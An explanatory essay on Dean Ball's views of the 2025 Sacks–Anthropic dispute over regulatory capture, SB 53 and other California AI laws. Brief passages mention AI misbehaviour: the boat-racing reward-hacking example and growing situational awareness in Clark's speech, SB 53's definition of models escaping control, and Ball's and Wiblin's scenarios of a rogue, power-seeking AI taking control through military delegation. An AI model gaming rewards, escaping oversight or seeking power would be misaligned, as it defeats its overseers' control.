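# Dean W. Ball on the October 2025 dispute between David Sacks and Anthropic

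## The dispute and Dean Ball's position in October 2025

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. He also blamed the company for a wave of state AI legislation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, is one of a handful of "frontier" developers, the firms that build the most capable AI systems. It has long argued in public that such systems could become dangerous.

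Dean W. Ball had left the White House two months earlier, after serving as the main staff drafter of the administration's AI strategy. He went back to writing about AI policy, and he is critical of most AI regulation but takes the technology's risks seriously.

The central term in the dispute is regulatory capture, which is when a firm or industry shapes rules, or the body that enforces them, to serve itself rather than the public. In one familiar version, a large company welcomes expensive rules because it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals cannot. This is why startups came up so often in the dispute.

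### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California, and published the text in his newsletter, Import AI, on 13 October 2025. The text, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), begins with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. Clark argued that with AI, the light is on and the shapes are real. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine."

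Clark also gave more concrete reasons for his fear. Developers set the initial conditions for a modern AI system and supply computing power, and the result is more complex than anything they could have designed part by part. They then test it to find out what it can do. Larger systems do better on useful work, but they also show more signs of situational awareness, meaning behaviour that suggests a system has some grasp of what it is and what is happening to it. Clark wrote that these signs had jumped in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. He did not claim that the model was conscious, and he said in a preamble that his argument did not depend on it. He was scared because nobody could fully explain or predict the behaviour.

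Clark also retold an experiment from his time at OpenAI in 2016, in which researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The boat kept circling back to collect the same bonus, crashing and catching fire on each lap, and never finished the race. Clark saw the same problem in rewarding a language model for an imperfect stand-in for "be helpful". He thought the stakes were rising because AI systems had begun to write parts of the tools and training code for the next generation. He described the state of AI in 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency", and said this was not yet self-improving AI.

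Clark's policy requests were modest by comparison. He wanted AI companies to tell far more people what worried them, and to listen to labor groups, religious leaders and others outside the field. "Force us to share economic data," he urged the public, and he wanted people to demand data on users' mental health and details of misaligned systems (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) as well. He did not ask for a licensing scheme or a pause. A suspicious reader could still point to one passage, where Clark observed that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and said he wanted policy ideas ready for that moment.

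On 14 October, Sacks quoted Clark's post on X and wrote, "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He added that the company "is principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Pietsch (2025) reported both sentences for Bloomberg the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

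These two charges need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. The first is that Anthropic talks up danger to get rules that favour it. The second is that most of the state activity would not have happened without Anthropic. A company could, for example, be entirely sincere about the danger and still be the main force behind state bills.

Clark did not mention state law or startups in his essay, so the second charge must have had another source. In *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Lee (2025) wrote that Sacks's post sharpened a frustration that had been building for months. Much of it came from a fight in Congress earlier that year.

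### The moratorium and SB 53

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and states have been legislating in its absence. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI-related bills in that year's sessions. About 320 of them dealt with deepfakes. Only about a dozen, in nine states, were "AI safety" bills, the kind Anthropic's warnings concern.

The White House wanted to stop most of this and backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Republicans tried to attach to the large budget bill of 2025. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, the administration reasoned that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. Anthropic opposed the moratorium as "too blunt". The Senate rejected the provision by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic was not alone in opposing it, but it stood out among the leading AI companies.

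Anthropic then endorsed California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, two weeks before Clark published his essay. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that critics had attacked the older bill for creating new liability for AI harms and for requiring developers to build in a way to shut down their models and cloud providers to check who their customers were. SB 53 does none of this. Before the final vote, legislators also removed a requirement for outside audits.

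The remaining requirements mostly concern disclosure, and two thresholds determine who must disclose. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or has started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

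| Provision of SB 53 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, by default every three months | Large frontier developers |
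| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers | All frontier developers |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure and reporting rules | Large frontier developers |

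"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The developer chooses the safety standards in its own framework, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

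Few companies came near these thresholds. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that they expected other major developers to cross it soon.

### A week of replies

Clark answered Sacks on X in a conciliatory tone. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI could well kill everyone and has little patience with Sacks, quoted the reply at length in *AI #138 Part 2*. Clark wrote that Anthropic had over 300,000 business customers, many of them startups, and that working with them had taught the company that simple rules help everyone if a size threshold protects small firms. He preferred federal rules, compared transparency requirements to labels on food and medicine, and said Anthropic had backed SB 53 because it was "lightweight" and would produce evidence for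 a later federal standard. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark told Bloomberg the attack was "perplexing" and described Anthropic as "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas.

According to Mowshowitz, Sacks had praised SB 53 the week before as a possible model for a national framework. If so, SB 53, the state AI law that Anthropic had most visibly supported, is unlikely to have been the part of the "frenzy" that Sacks minded most.

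Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, took a different line from Sacks and criticised AI safety organisations more broadly. He granted that they employ smart people who do good technical work, but complained that they hire people who already agree with them. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent, why so many forecasters of AI progress depend on one funder, Open Philanthropy, and how often these groups talk to people who sell or use AI in ordinary life. He also imagined somebody in 1997 studying whether Google's search engine could help a bioterrorist and deciding that search is a threat to mankind.

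Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher whom Sacks's post had irked, accepted some of this criticism. He conceded that parts of the safety movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that it had lobbied the previous administration with some success. Krishnan was harsher elsewhere. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him on an "AI safety industrial complex" that was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. This is close to Sacks's second charge, but directed at a whole movement instead of one company.

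Sacks denied that he was going after Anthropic. A Bloomberg column, most likely Lee's, had argued that the administration was targeting the company because of its principles. "Nothing could be further from the truth," Sacks replied, noting that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's strategy had been to "position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president and had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", which gives Sacks's claim some support but has no bearing on whether the company's warnings were a ploy.

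The following week Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that Greylock had invested in the company. Sacks replied that Hoffman was "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump".

Amodei himself replied on 21 October. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) addressed Sacks's complaints without naming him. He wrote that Anthropic held a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and had praised the President's AI Action Plan. It had disagreed with "a single proposed amendment", the moratorium, because it would have blocked state regulation without creating any federal rule to replace it. Startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, he added, and the company had proposed an early version of the $500 million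 exemption in SB 53 to protect them.

Amodei slightly overstated that exemption. He wrote that SB 53 applies only to the very largest companies, but a developer with less revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to report incidents, publish basic facts about its models and follow the whistleblower rules. It is exempt from the framework requirement and the fines, which were the provisions most likely to hurt a small firm.

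Sacks and Amodei both disliked a "patchwork" of state laws and said they favoured a national standard. They differed over whether the federal government should stop the states from regulating before it wrote its own rules, or leave them alone until it had written some. This dispute reflected a disagreement about the technology. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". In his reading, Sacks sees gradual improvement in a healthy market, while Clark expects AI to start improving itself.

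### Where Ball stood

Ball came to AI policy from a free-market background. He began his writing career at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, and started *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI and governance. In *Biography*, Ball describes his government job as senior adviser on AI and other new technologies in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). There he was the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the strategy the administration published in July 2025. He left in mid-August, became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and resumed the newsletter.

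Both sides of the October dispute had supported the Action Plan. Krishnan was another of its authors. Anthropic welcomed it and noted in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations matched what it had told OSTP in the spring, though it also wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers. In a June 2026 interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball described the drafting as an odd exercise in writing for two audiences, the Washington of the day and the same officials a little later, once they had come to take very powerful AI more seriously.

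Sacks's allies could easily dismiss nearly everyone who spoke up for Anthropic in October 2025. Clark and Amodei were defending their own company, Hoffman's firm owned part of it, and Mowshowitz had been fighting Sacks for some time. Ball was harder to dismiss because he had worked alongside Sacks, had written much of the policy Sacks was promoting, and was already sceptical of regulation. If he found Anthropic sincere, or found that the state bills had other causes, loyalty to the company or fondness for the bills would not explain it. Any agreement with Sacks would also count for more from him than from someone who thought the risks imaginary. He was not neutral, however, since he had a stake in the reputation of the Action Plan, and his biography lists METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, among the groups he advises.

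Ball has since joined OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) broke the news on 18 June 2026 that he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures. Graves and Bodach (2026), in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, gave his start date as 6 July and said he would stay at the Foundation for American Innovation as a non-resident senior fellow. Strategic Futures works on OpenAI's frontier AI policy and internal governance; a different department handles lobbying. Ball said he would keep an independent public voice. He was still in the post in late October 2026, when The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) covered a lecture he gave at Harvard.

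Ball wrote his October 2025 comments more than eight months before he joined OpenAI, and his early 2026 comments on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also came before he joined. From July 2026 on, he has worked for a company that gains when Anthropic loses, so his criticism of Anthropic from that period needs more corroboration than his praise does.

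## The charge of regulatory capture through fear

Ball does not seem to have commented publicly on Sacks's post, or on the essay by Clark that provoked it. Mowshowitz collected reactions from several people who follow AI policy, but none from Ball. Ball's 23 October essay in Hyperdimensional, *Turning a Blind Eye*, is about California's AI laws and mentions neither Sacks nor Anthropic. His view of the charge therefore has to be inferred from what he said about related subjects.

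Ball came closest to addressing the charge in a post on X about a week after Sacks's. Amazon's cloud business had suffered large outages and promptly filed incident reports, as big cloud companies normally do. In the post, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #139*, Ball imagined somebody proposing the same practice for large cyber incidents involving frontier AI. He wrote that many people in Washington would call the idea "ea/doomer-coded", meaning associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety. Ball thought this was silly. In his view, companies that run important infrastructure report their failures because that is what grown-ups do, "not in a bid for 'regulatory capture'".

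Ball put the phrase in quotation marks a week after Sacks had made it a popular insult, so he may well have had Sacks in mind, though he didn't say so. He added that incident reporting was only an example and that his real complaint was the poor quality of the whole debate. Still, he plainly did not think that asking for a reporting rule is a sign of wanting to capture the regulator, and SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, contains a reporting rule of roughly this kind. The post leaves open what he thought of Anthropic's motives.

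Ball had also been at The Curve, the conference where Clark gave his speech. In *The Future and Its Friends*, Ball (2025) wrote about the "safetyists" he met there, his word for people who prioritize preventing severe AI harms. He thought few of them would support rules that made the good uses of AI impossible. He published this on 10 October, four days before Sacks's post, so he was not replying to that post.

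### What the charge requires

Sacks made several claims in one sentence. To most readers, accusing Anthropic of a capture strategy based on fear-mongering implies that its leaders don't believe in the dangers they describe, or knowingly exaggerate them. It also implies that the rules they ask for would burden competitors more than Anthropic, and that Anthropic wants the rules for that reason.

If Clark means what he says, the claim about belief is false. The claim about motive also loses most of its support, because a person who thinks AI could go badly wrong already has a reason to want rules, without any hidden motive. Mixed motives remain possible, since people can sincerely hold a principle and also welcome the profit it brings them.

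However, an advocate's sincerity does not affect who pays for a regulation. The owner of a large dairy may honestly fear raw milk and campaign for a pasteurisation law that small dairies cannot afford to follow, and the law would still reduce her competition. Whether the rules Anthropic favours would have a similar effect depends on what they require.

### Whether Anthropic means it

Several people immediately vouched for Clark's sincerity. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that it was "obvious they are sincere". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball's think tank, asked whether Sacks had considered that Clark might be sincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the governance researcher, also vouched for Clark and argued that the essay would sound so unhinged to ordinary people that nobody would publish it without believing it.

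Roon's word probably counts most, since he worked for Anthropic's main competitor and had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic. The others were friendlier to Clark or to his cause, so they were less disinterested, though his friends were in a good position to judge whether he was lying.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has some merit. An executive who wanted to scare legislators into passing a useful law would presumably write something more sober than Clark did. Clark compared his company to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says it is a hammer. He also described calling Amodei early in the morning or late at night to say he was worried that Amodei kept being right about how fast AI would improve.

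But strange warnings can also work as advertising, because a company that says its product may be waking up is also saying that the product is very powerful. Earlier in 2025, the hosts of All-In, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, suggested that Anthropic's warnings coincided with its fundraising. The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because frontier AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will fall near a funding round. Albergotti judged both Clark and Amodei sincere, and said the idea that safety talk is just a commercial tactic was convenient for "accelerationists", who want AI built fast with few rules.

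Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain away. In a piece that Mowshowitz discusses, Dan Primack of Axios found hypocrisy on both sides. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of something he and his allies were attempting, and Anthropic was urging "appropriate fear" while racing to build more capable AI. Mowshowitz, who had warmly defended Clark the week before, called the second complaint the correct accusation to make against Anthropic. The company usually answers that others will build such systems anyway, and that it is better to have a careful developer at the front. People can honestly believe this, but it is also what an ambitious company would like to believe, so an outsider can't infer good or bad faith from the racing alone.

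Sacks gave more than one account of Anthropic's motives. In his exchange with Reid Hoffman, he made an ideological charge, saying that the real issue was the company's agenda "to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states, as 404 Media reported in *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. A company could want both to spread its politics and to squeeze out startups, but evidence of one aim is not evidence of the other. The two charges also fit together a little awkwardly, because the ideological one assumes that Anthropic has convictions.

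### How dangerous Ball thinks AI is

Clark is harder to suspect of putting on a show if informed people outside the AI companies share his fears, and Ball's own estimates suggest that some do. On 24 September 2025, three weeks before the dispute, Ball recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast often covers AI risk. When the host, Rob Wiblin, asked how likely superintelligence was within 20 years, Ball said upwards of 80 percent, maybe 90. He thought AI was on course to reach general superintelligence in five to ten years, or a little longer.

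Somebody with those numbers does not think Clark is telling ghost stories. Ball parts from him over what happens next.

Ball doubts that a superintelligence would be like a god that could design tiny machines in its head and take over the world overnight, because intelligence alone cannot solve some problems. An AI would also need access to the physical world, where equipment is replaced slowly. The United States, for example, has nuclear submarines that are not due to retire until the 2050s. He put the odds of a model "going rogue" and becoming an enemy of humanity at quite low, but not zero. His reason was mostly economic. War, he argued, is expensive and leaves less to go round, whereas the most successful conquerors of modern times have been businesses. He guessed that an AI that wanted power and its own survival would therefore try to create enormous economic value.

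Wiblin pressed him on this with a scenario in which armies hand most of their decisions to AI because it is faster than any officer and each army wants to keep up with the rest. An AI in that position would hardly need an uprising to stage a coup. Ball replied that during his recent time in government, the trouble was getting the military to use AI at all. He doubted that a democratic government would give up control in this way, but admitted that an autocracy was harder to predict. His answer is good for the next few years but weaker for the period Wiblin was asking about, by which time Ball himself expects machines to be better than people at every kind of thinking.

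Clark's worry is based on how current models behave, including signs that they have some grasp of their own situation. Ball doesn't really dispute that developers have imperfect control over their systems, but he and Clark disagree about how much harm this is likely to do. Ball told Wiblin that he did not expect anyone to "solve" the problem of misaligned AI, and that he thought society would muddle through well enough.

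Ball is more worried about misuse, which he called a real risk. He rejected the argument that holding the wrongdoer liable is enough, joking that if a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, he looked forward to suing al-Qaeda. He thinks AI companies have some responsibility to guard against harms that people have already discussed at length.

He also described a slower loss, in which AI systems do nearly all the mental work, a few people grow rich by owning chokepoints (for instance, a rule that only a human lawyer may appear in court), and most others are left with whatever they can do for one another, such as care work. Ball compared this with the agricultural revolution, which left people less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, according to a reading of the evidence that he finds persuasive but acknowledges is disputed.

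Wiblin asked how someone with these concerns could oppose most AI regulation. Ball answered that we are still far from understanding the problem, and that "regulation invites path dependency" because early rules tend to stay in place and steer whatever comes after them. His example was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He thought it could plausibly become a check on the power of the big AI companies. He feared that governments acting too soon would lock in a bad arrangement and so help bring about the future they were trying to avoid.

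Ball's objection differs from Sacks's, which attacks the people asking for rules. Ball's argument applies equally to honest and cynical advocates, so if he is right about path dependency, Clark's sincerity does not protect against a bad law.

### Who would gain from the rules

Neil Chilson, who opposes nearly all AI-specific regulation, defended Sacks's sentence more carefully than Sacks had, in a thread that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Chilson began by saying that he thought Anthropic's staff were "deeply sincere", which gives up the claim that they don't believe their own warnings. He then pointed to Amodei's explanation that he wants a national transparency standard because it would help lawmakers decide whether to do more.

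Chilson therefore sees disclosure as a first step. In his account, Congress becomes alarmed by what it learns about the AI companies and requires tests before a developer can release a model. Companies that now need the government's approval to do business invest in influence, and sooner or later some of them control the process.

Chilson borrowed an old idea from the economics of regulation, the coalition of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers welcomed the bans because they closed the legal sellers for a day. In his version, Anthropic is the Baptist, some other company may well capture the regulators, and Anthropic's good intentions will make no difference to the result.

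Mowshowitz accepted that Chilson was arguing in good faith, but thought he had defended a claim that Sacks never made. When people hear that a company has a regulatory capture strategy, they assume that the company itself hopes to capture its regulators. Anthropic would be badly placed to do that, because it would have to compete for official favour with OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and in October 2025 Sacks was in the White House. "Fear-mongering" is also misleading, since it normally implies that the speaker is misrepresenting the danger. Someone who shouts that your child has run into the street is trying to frighten you, but you would be grateful for the warning because it is accurate.

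Mowshowitz accepted the general point that regulation tends to become captured over time unless its designers plan against it. He also agreed that this reduces how much regulation is worth having, in some fields to none. But he thinks AI is dangerous enough that regulating it is worth the risk of capture.

The middle step of Chilson's argument is the weakest. SB 53 requires developers to publish and report information, but nobody needs California's permission to release a model, so the state has few favours to grant. Capture becomes a much bigger worry once a regulator has to approve releases. Chilson has some basis for saying that Anthropic wants such approval, at least in some form, since Mowshowitz agrees that the company wants testing before deployment. But Congress would still have to look at the evidence and choose to act on it, and the evidence might turn out to be unremarkable. Chilson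 gives people who already distrust regulators a decent reason to oppose transparency rules, but that reason supports a much weaker charge than the one Sacks made.

SB 53, which Anthropic backed, would do little to hold back startups, because its most expensive requirements don't apply to smaller developers. Anthropic's response to SB 1047, the tougher California bill of 2024, also fits badly with Sacks's story. That bill was a better opportunity to get heavy rules that would keep rivals out, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic pressed for a weaker version and then declined to endorse the result.

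Anthropic's position against its large competitors is less clear-cut. It was already publishing a safety framework before California required one, so a disclosure law burdens it less than a rival that would rather not publish one. Anthropic's sincerity does not remove this advantage, but the advantage is small because companies of this size can afford to write a safety framework and the law caps the fines.

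Ball mostly liked SB 53, which he called "really-not-very-harmful-and-actually-in-many-ways-good" in *Turning a Blind Eye*. He thought AI laws as a whole had probably already kept new companies out of some markets, which is close to Sacks's complaint. But he considered many of California's other new AI laws far more burdensome than SB 53, and the AI safety community had not been promoting those. On his account, then, the harm to new companies would come mostly from laws other than the one Anthropic asked for.

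### The charge in 2026

In July 2026, shortly after Ball started work at OpenAI, Sacks made the same accusation against him. As Chinese AI models became more capable, Ball predicted that the administration would end up creating regulatory risk around their use, which he called "their best strategy". Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, since his new employer would benefit. Ball later wrote that he did not favour using "ill-justified" soft law, official pressure that stops short of a binding rule, to discourage the use of Chinese models. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) covered the exchange.

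Sacks had a point about who would benefit, since both OpenAI and Anthropic would gain if American businesses avoided Chinese models. But he had little evidence of motive beyond Ball's employer. Predicting what officials will do is different from asking them to do it, although a phrase like "best strategy" makes the two easy to confuse. Almost anyone who works on policy at an AI company could face this accusation, because some possible rule would nearly always suit the company.

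The following month, the investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that, according to people he trusted, Amodei had suggested Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this "hubristic" and again described Amodei's strategy as regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Anthropic denies that Amodei ever said it. Even if he did, the remark would be evidence of extraordinary confidence in the company's prospects, but little evidence of why it supports particular laws.

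The "DMV" in Fortune's headline is the state office that issues driving licences in much of the United States. The name suggests the kind of regulator Chilson had warned about, one that decides who may operate. In October 2025 Sacks had been complaining about a company whose main legislative success was a disclosure law.

Amodei rarely posts on X, but he replied there. Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026) summarises his argument that the rules Anthropic supports slow the frontier labs and leave smaller rivals room, because they exempt companies below set levels of revenue or training spending and cover only the most advanced models. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but it does not address Chilson's worry about the influence that the few large firms above the threshold would have over an agency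 whose approval they needed.

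## The charge that Anthropic drove the state AI laws

Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for the rush of AI legislation in the states. Testing that claim means looking at which laws passed and who wanted them. Ball did some of this for California in *Turning a Blind Eye*, published in Hyperdimensional nine days after Sacks's post. The essay is about the wider quarrel between accelerationists and safetyists, but if Ball is right about where the bad laws come from, Sacks was blaming the wrong people.

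Governor Newsom signed eight AI-related bills that session. Ball complained that anyone listening to the two camps would think SB 53 was the only one that mattered, although he ranked it among the lightest of the eight. He thought some of the others were among the worst laws he had seen in ten years of watching state policy. He blamed "the protectors of the status quo", who in his view nearly always drive politics and who had kept legislating while the two camps fought.

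Ball never says exactly who these protectors are. By the end of the essay he blames the "machine of American policymaking", which is closer to a habit of legislatures than a group of people. But he had already complained in 2024, in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, that SB 1047 was far from the only California AI bill worth discussing, so he did not invent the theory to help Anthropic. He wanted people to look at AB 3211, a bill on labelling AI-generated content, which failed that year and partly came back in 2025.

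### AB 325 and the bed and breakfast

AB 325 amends the Cartwright Act, California's 1907 antitrust law. It concerns the "common pricing algorithm", defined as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. Ball pointed out that the definition makes no exception for public data and that the two persons could be colleagues, so if a shop's two employees use a spreadsheet of rivals' prices to set their own, the spreadsheet counts as a common pricing algorithm.

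Ball asked readers to imagine running an independent bed and breakfast and setting room rates with a cheap tool that factors in what nearby chain hotels charge. Because AB 325 does not define "use", "coerce", "set" or "adopt", he thought it might accidentally regulate almost every market transaction in the state.

The definition is as broad as Ball says, but merely having a common pricing algorithm is legal. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2026), prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends. Ball quotes only the coercion clause. The innkeeper in his example looks at the hotels' rates and chooses her own. She has no agreement with the hotels and has coerced nobody, so she has broken neither rule.

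A hostile lawyer would have to read "coerce" broadly to apply the law to her. Suppose she orders her desk clerk to charge whatever the software recommends. The clerk is "another person" and might lose his job if he refused. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #140*, agreed that legislators should have excluded cases where both people work at the same business, but he considered "coerce" a rather strict term and expected courts to read it narrowly. He thought officials would use the law almost entirely against outside pricing software like RealPage's, where one could reasonably call the result price fixing.

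Ball's example fits an earlier draft of the bill much better. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that draft prohibited anyone from using a common pricing algorithm if they knew, or should have known, that somebody else would use it for similar products. An innkeeper with a popular pricing tool could easily have broken that rule. Legislators then narrowed the bill. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) reports that they also dropped an initial plan to ban algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data.

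Ball also got the penalties partly wrong. He wrote that AB 325 imposes civil penalties of up to $6 million per violation. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the higher penalties come from a companion bill, SB 763, which Newsom signed the same day, and the $6 million is a criminal fine for corporations. The new civil penalty is capped at $1 million, which is still a large sum for a bed and breakfast.

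Ball missed a better argument, which is that AB 325 makes an antitrust conspiracy easier to plead under California law than it is in federal court. A federal plaintiff generally has to plead facts that rule out the possibility that the firms acted independently. Adams James, Ohana and Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, summarise the change as the same prohibited conduct with a lower pleading standard. The innkeeper's conduct is no more illegal than before, but a weak lawsuit against her is more likely to get past the first stage, which matters because small businesses struggle to pay for lawyers.

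Even a narrow reading of the text would not have reassured Ball, because he expected officials to ignore the law until they wanted to punish someone. He compared it to the New York statute that state officials had used against Donald Trump, and to a federal statute that the Trump administration was then using against Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had pursued him.

Mowshowitz trusts judges more. He thinks they can usually tell when somebody is reading a statute absurdly, and he retells a story about a man in London who keeps boxes of snails in office buildings to claim a tax break for farms. An English court has dismissed that kind of scheme as a sham. A sensible judge would help the innkeeper at the end of her case, but Ball was worried about the power to bring the case at all.

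### AB 853 and the labelling of content

AB 853 extends the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, which requires providers of widely used generative AI to label what their systems produce. The new law adds duties for online platforms, websites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and recorders. Ball thought it revived large parts of AB 3211.

He wrote that the rule for "large online platforms" covers services like Airbnb and Uber, and asked whether he really needed a way to screen Airbnb reviews for synthetic content. The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) reproduces, limits the rule to social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than two million monthly users. Airbnb and Uber don't obviously belong on that list. A covered platform must check for provenance data (a record of a file's origin) already attached in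 a standard format, and show users what it finds. It doesn't have to determine whether a machine wrote a review.

Ball's objection to the hosting rule is stronger. From January 2027, a site like Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, may not "knowingly" offer a generative AI system that lacks the required labels. Ball quotes the word "knowingly" but gives it too little weight when he concludes that hosts must ensure every model complies. He is right that the law is unclear about which models it covers. The 2024 act applies to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and nobody has defined a "user". A website's owner can count its visitors, but no one counts the people who download open models and run them on their own computers. The hosting clause also does not repeat the threshold, so an aggressive official might try to apply it to small models.

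Ball called the rule a "sledgehammer", but Mowshowitz would not worry about it if he ran Hugging Face, since he thinks any reasonable effort to identify models that might have a million users should be enough. The fines support his view, because they are $5,000 per violation and the law does not list hosts among the AI providers, platforms and device makers for whom each day counts as a new violation.

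A simpler rule covers recording devices. Any device first produced for sale in California from 2028 onwards must offer to embed a hidden label with the maker's name, the device and the time of recording, and must do so by default. Ball likes the general idea because he suspects that human-made content will become scarce and that labelling it will be more useful than labelling everything else. But he objected to the rule's reach, because it applies to nearly anything with a camera or microphone, which could include the household robots and AI gadgets that startups were just beginning to build.

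The law's text supports him. It requires only what is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards, but unlike SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, it makes no allowance for small companies. That makes it a better candidate than SB 53 for a California AI law that might damage startups.

### Who wanted these laws

Ball agreed with Sacks that the states were regulating too much. He called AI the most heavily regulated new consumer technology of its general kind in modern history. Mowshowitz disagreed. In his reply to Sacks, he argued that states always respond to an important new technology with many bad bills, and that some people do the thankless job of stopping them every year.

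Neither of the laws Ball attacked came from the AI safety movement or from Anthropic. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, co-sponsored AB 325. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 853* (2025) names the California Initiative on Technology and Democracy as the source of the labelling law. Another of the eight, SB 243 on companion chatbots, arose from a dispute over child safety. Mowshowitz could remember Anthropic endorsing only one state bill outright, SB 53, and thought the company would oppose most of the others if asked.

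Three weeks before his essay on the California laws, Ball had suggested another cause. States had spent years trying to regulate social media and had mostly failed because of legal and constitutional barriers. He guessed that part of the trend came from pressure to regulate something, which had kept building until states turned to AI. This explanation fits the laws on chatbots and content labels fairly well, but it fits AB 325 less well, since California had been policing price fixing for more than a century.

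Sacks could instead argue that Anthropic shares the blame for bills it never wanted, because it opposed the moratorium, which might have blocked some of these laws. This argument has some merit, since anyone who helps keep the states free to legislate should expect some bad laws. But 99 senators voted to drop the moratorium, and it is hard to believe that one AI company's opposition decided the vote.

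Ball's evidence is also limited, because he examined only the bills that became law in one state in one session. Safety advocates were active in other states. In New York, the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill Mowshowitz compares to SB 53, was waiting for the governor's signature. Counting such bills would give the safety movement a larger share of the activity, but still far less than half, since MultiState found only about a dozen safety bills among 1,102.

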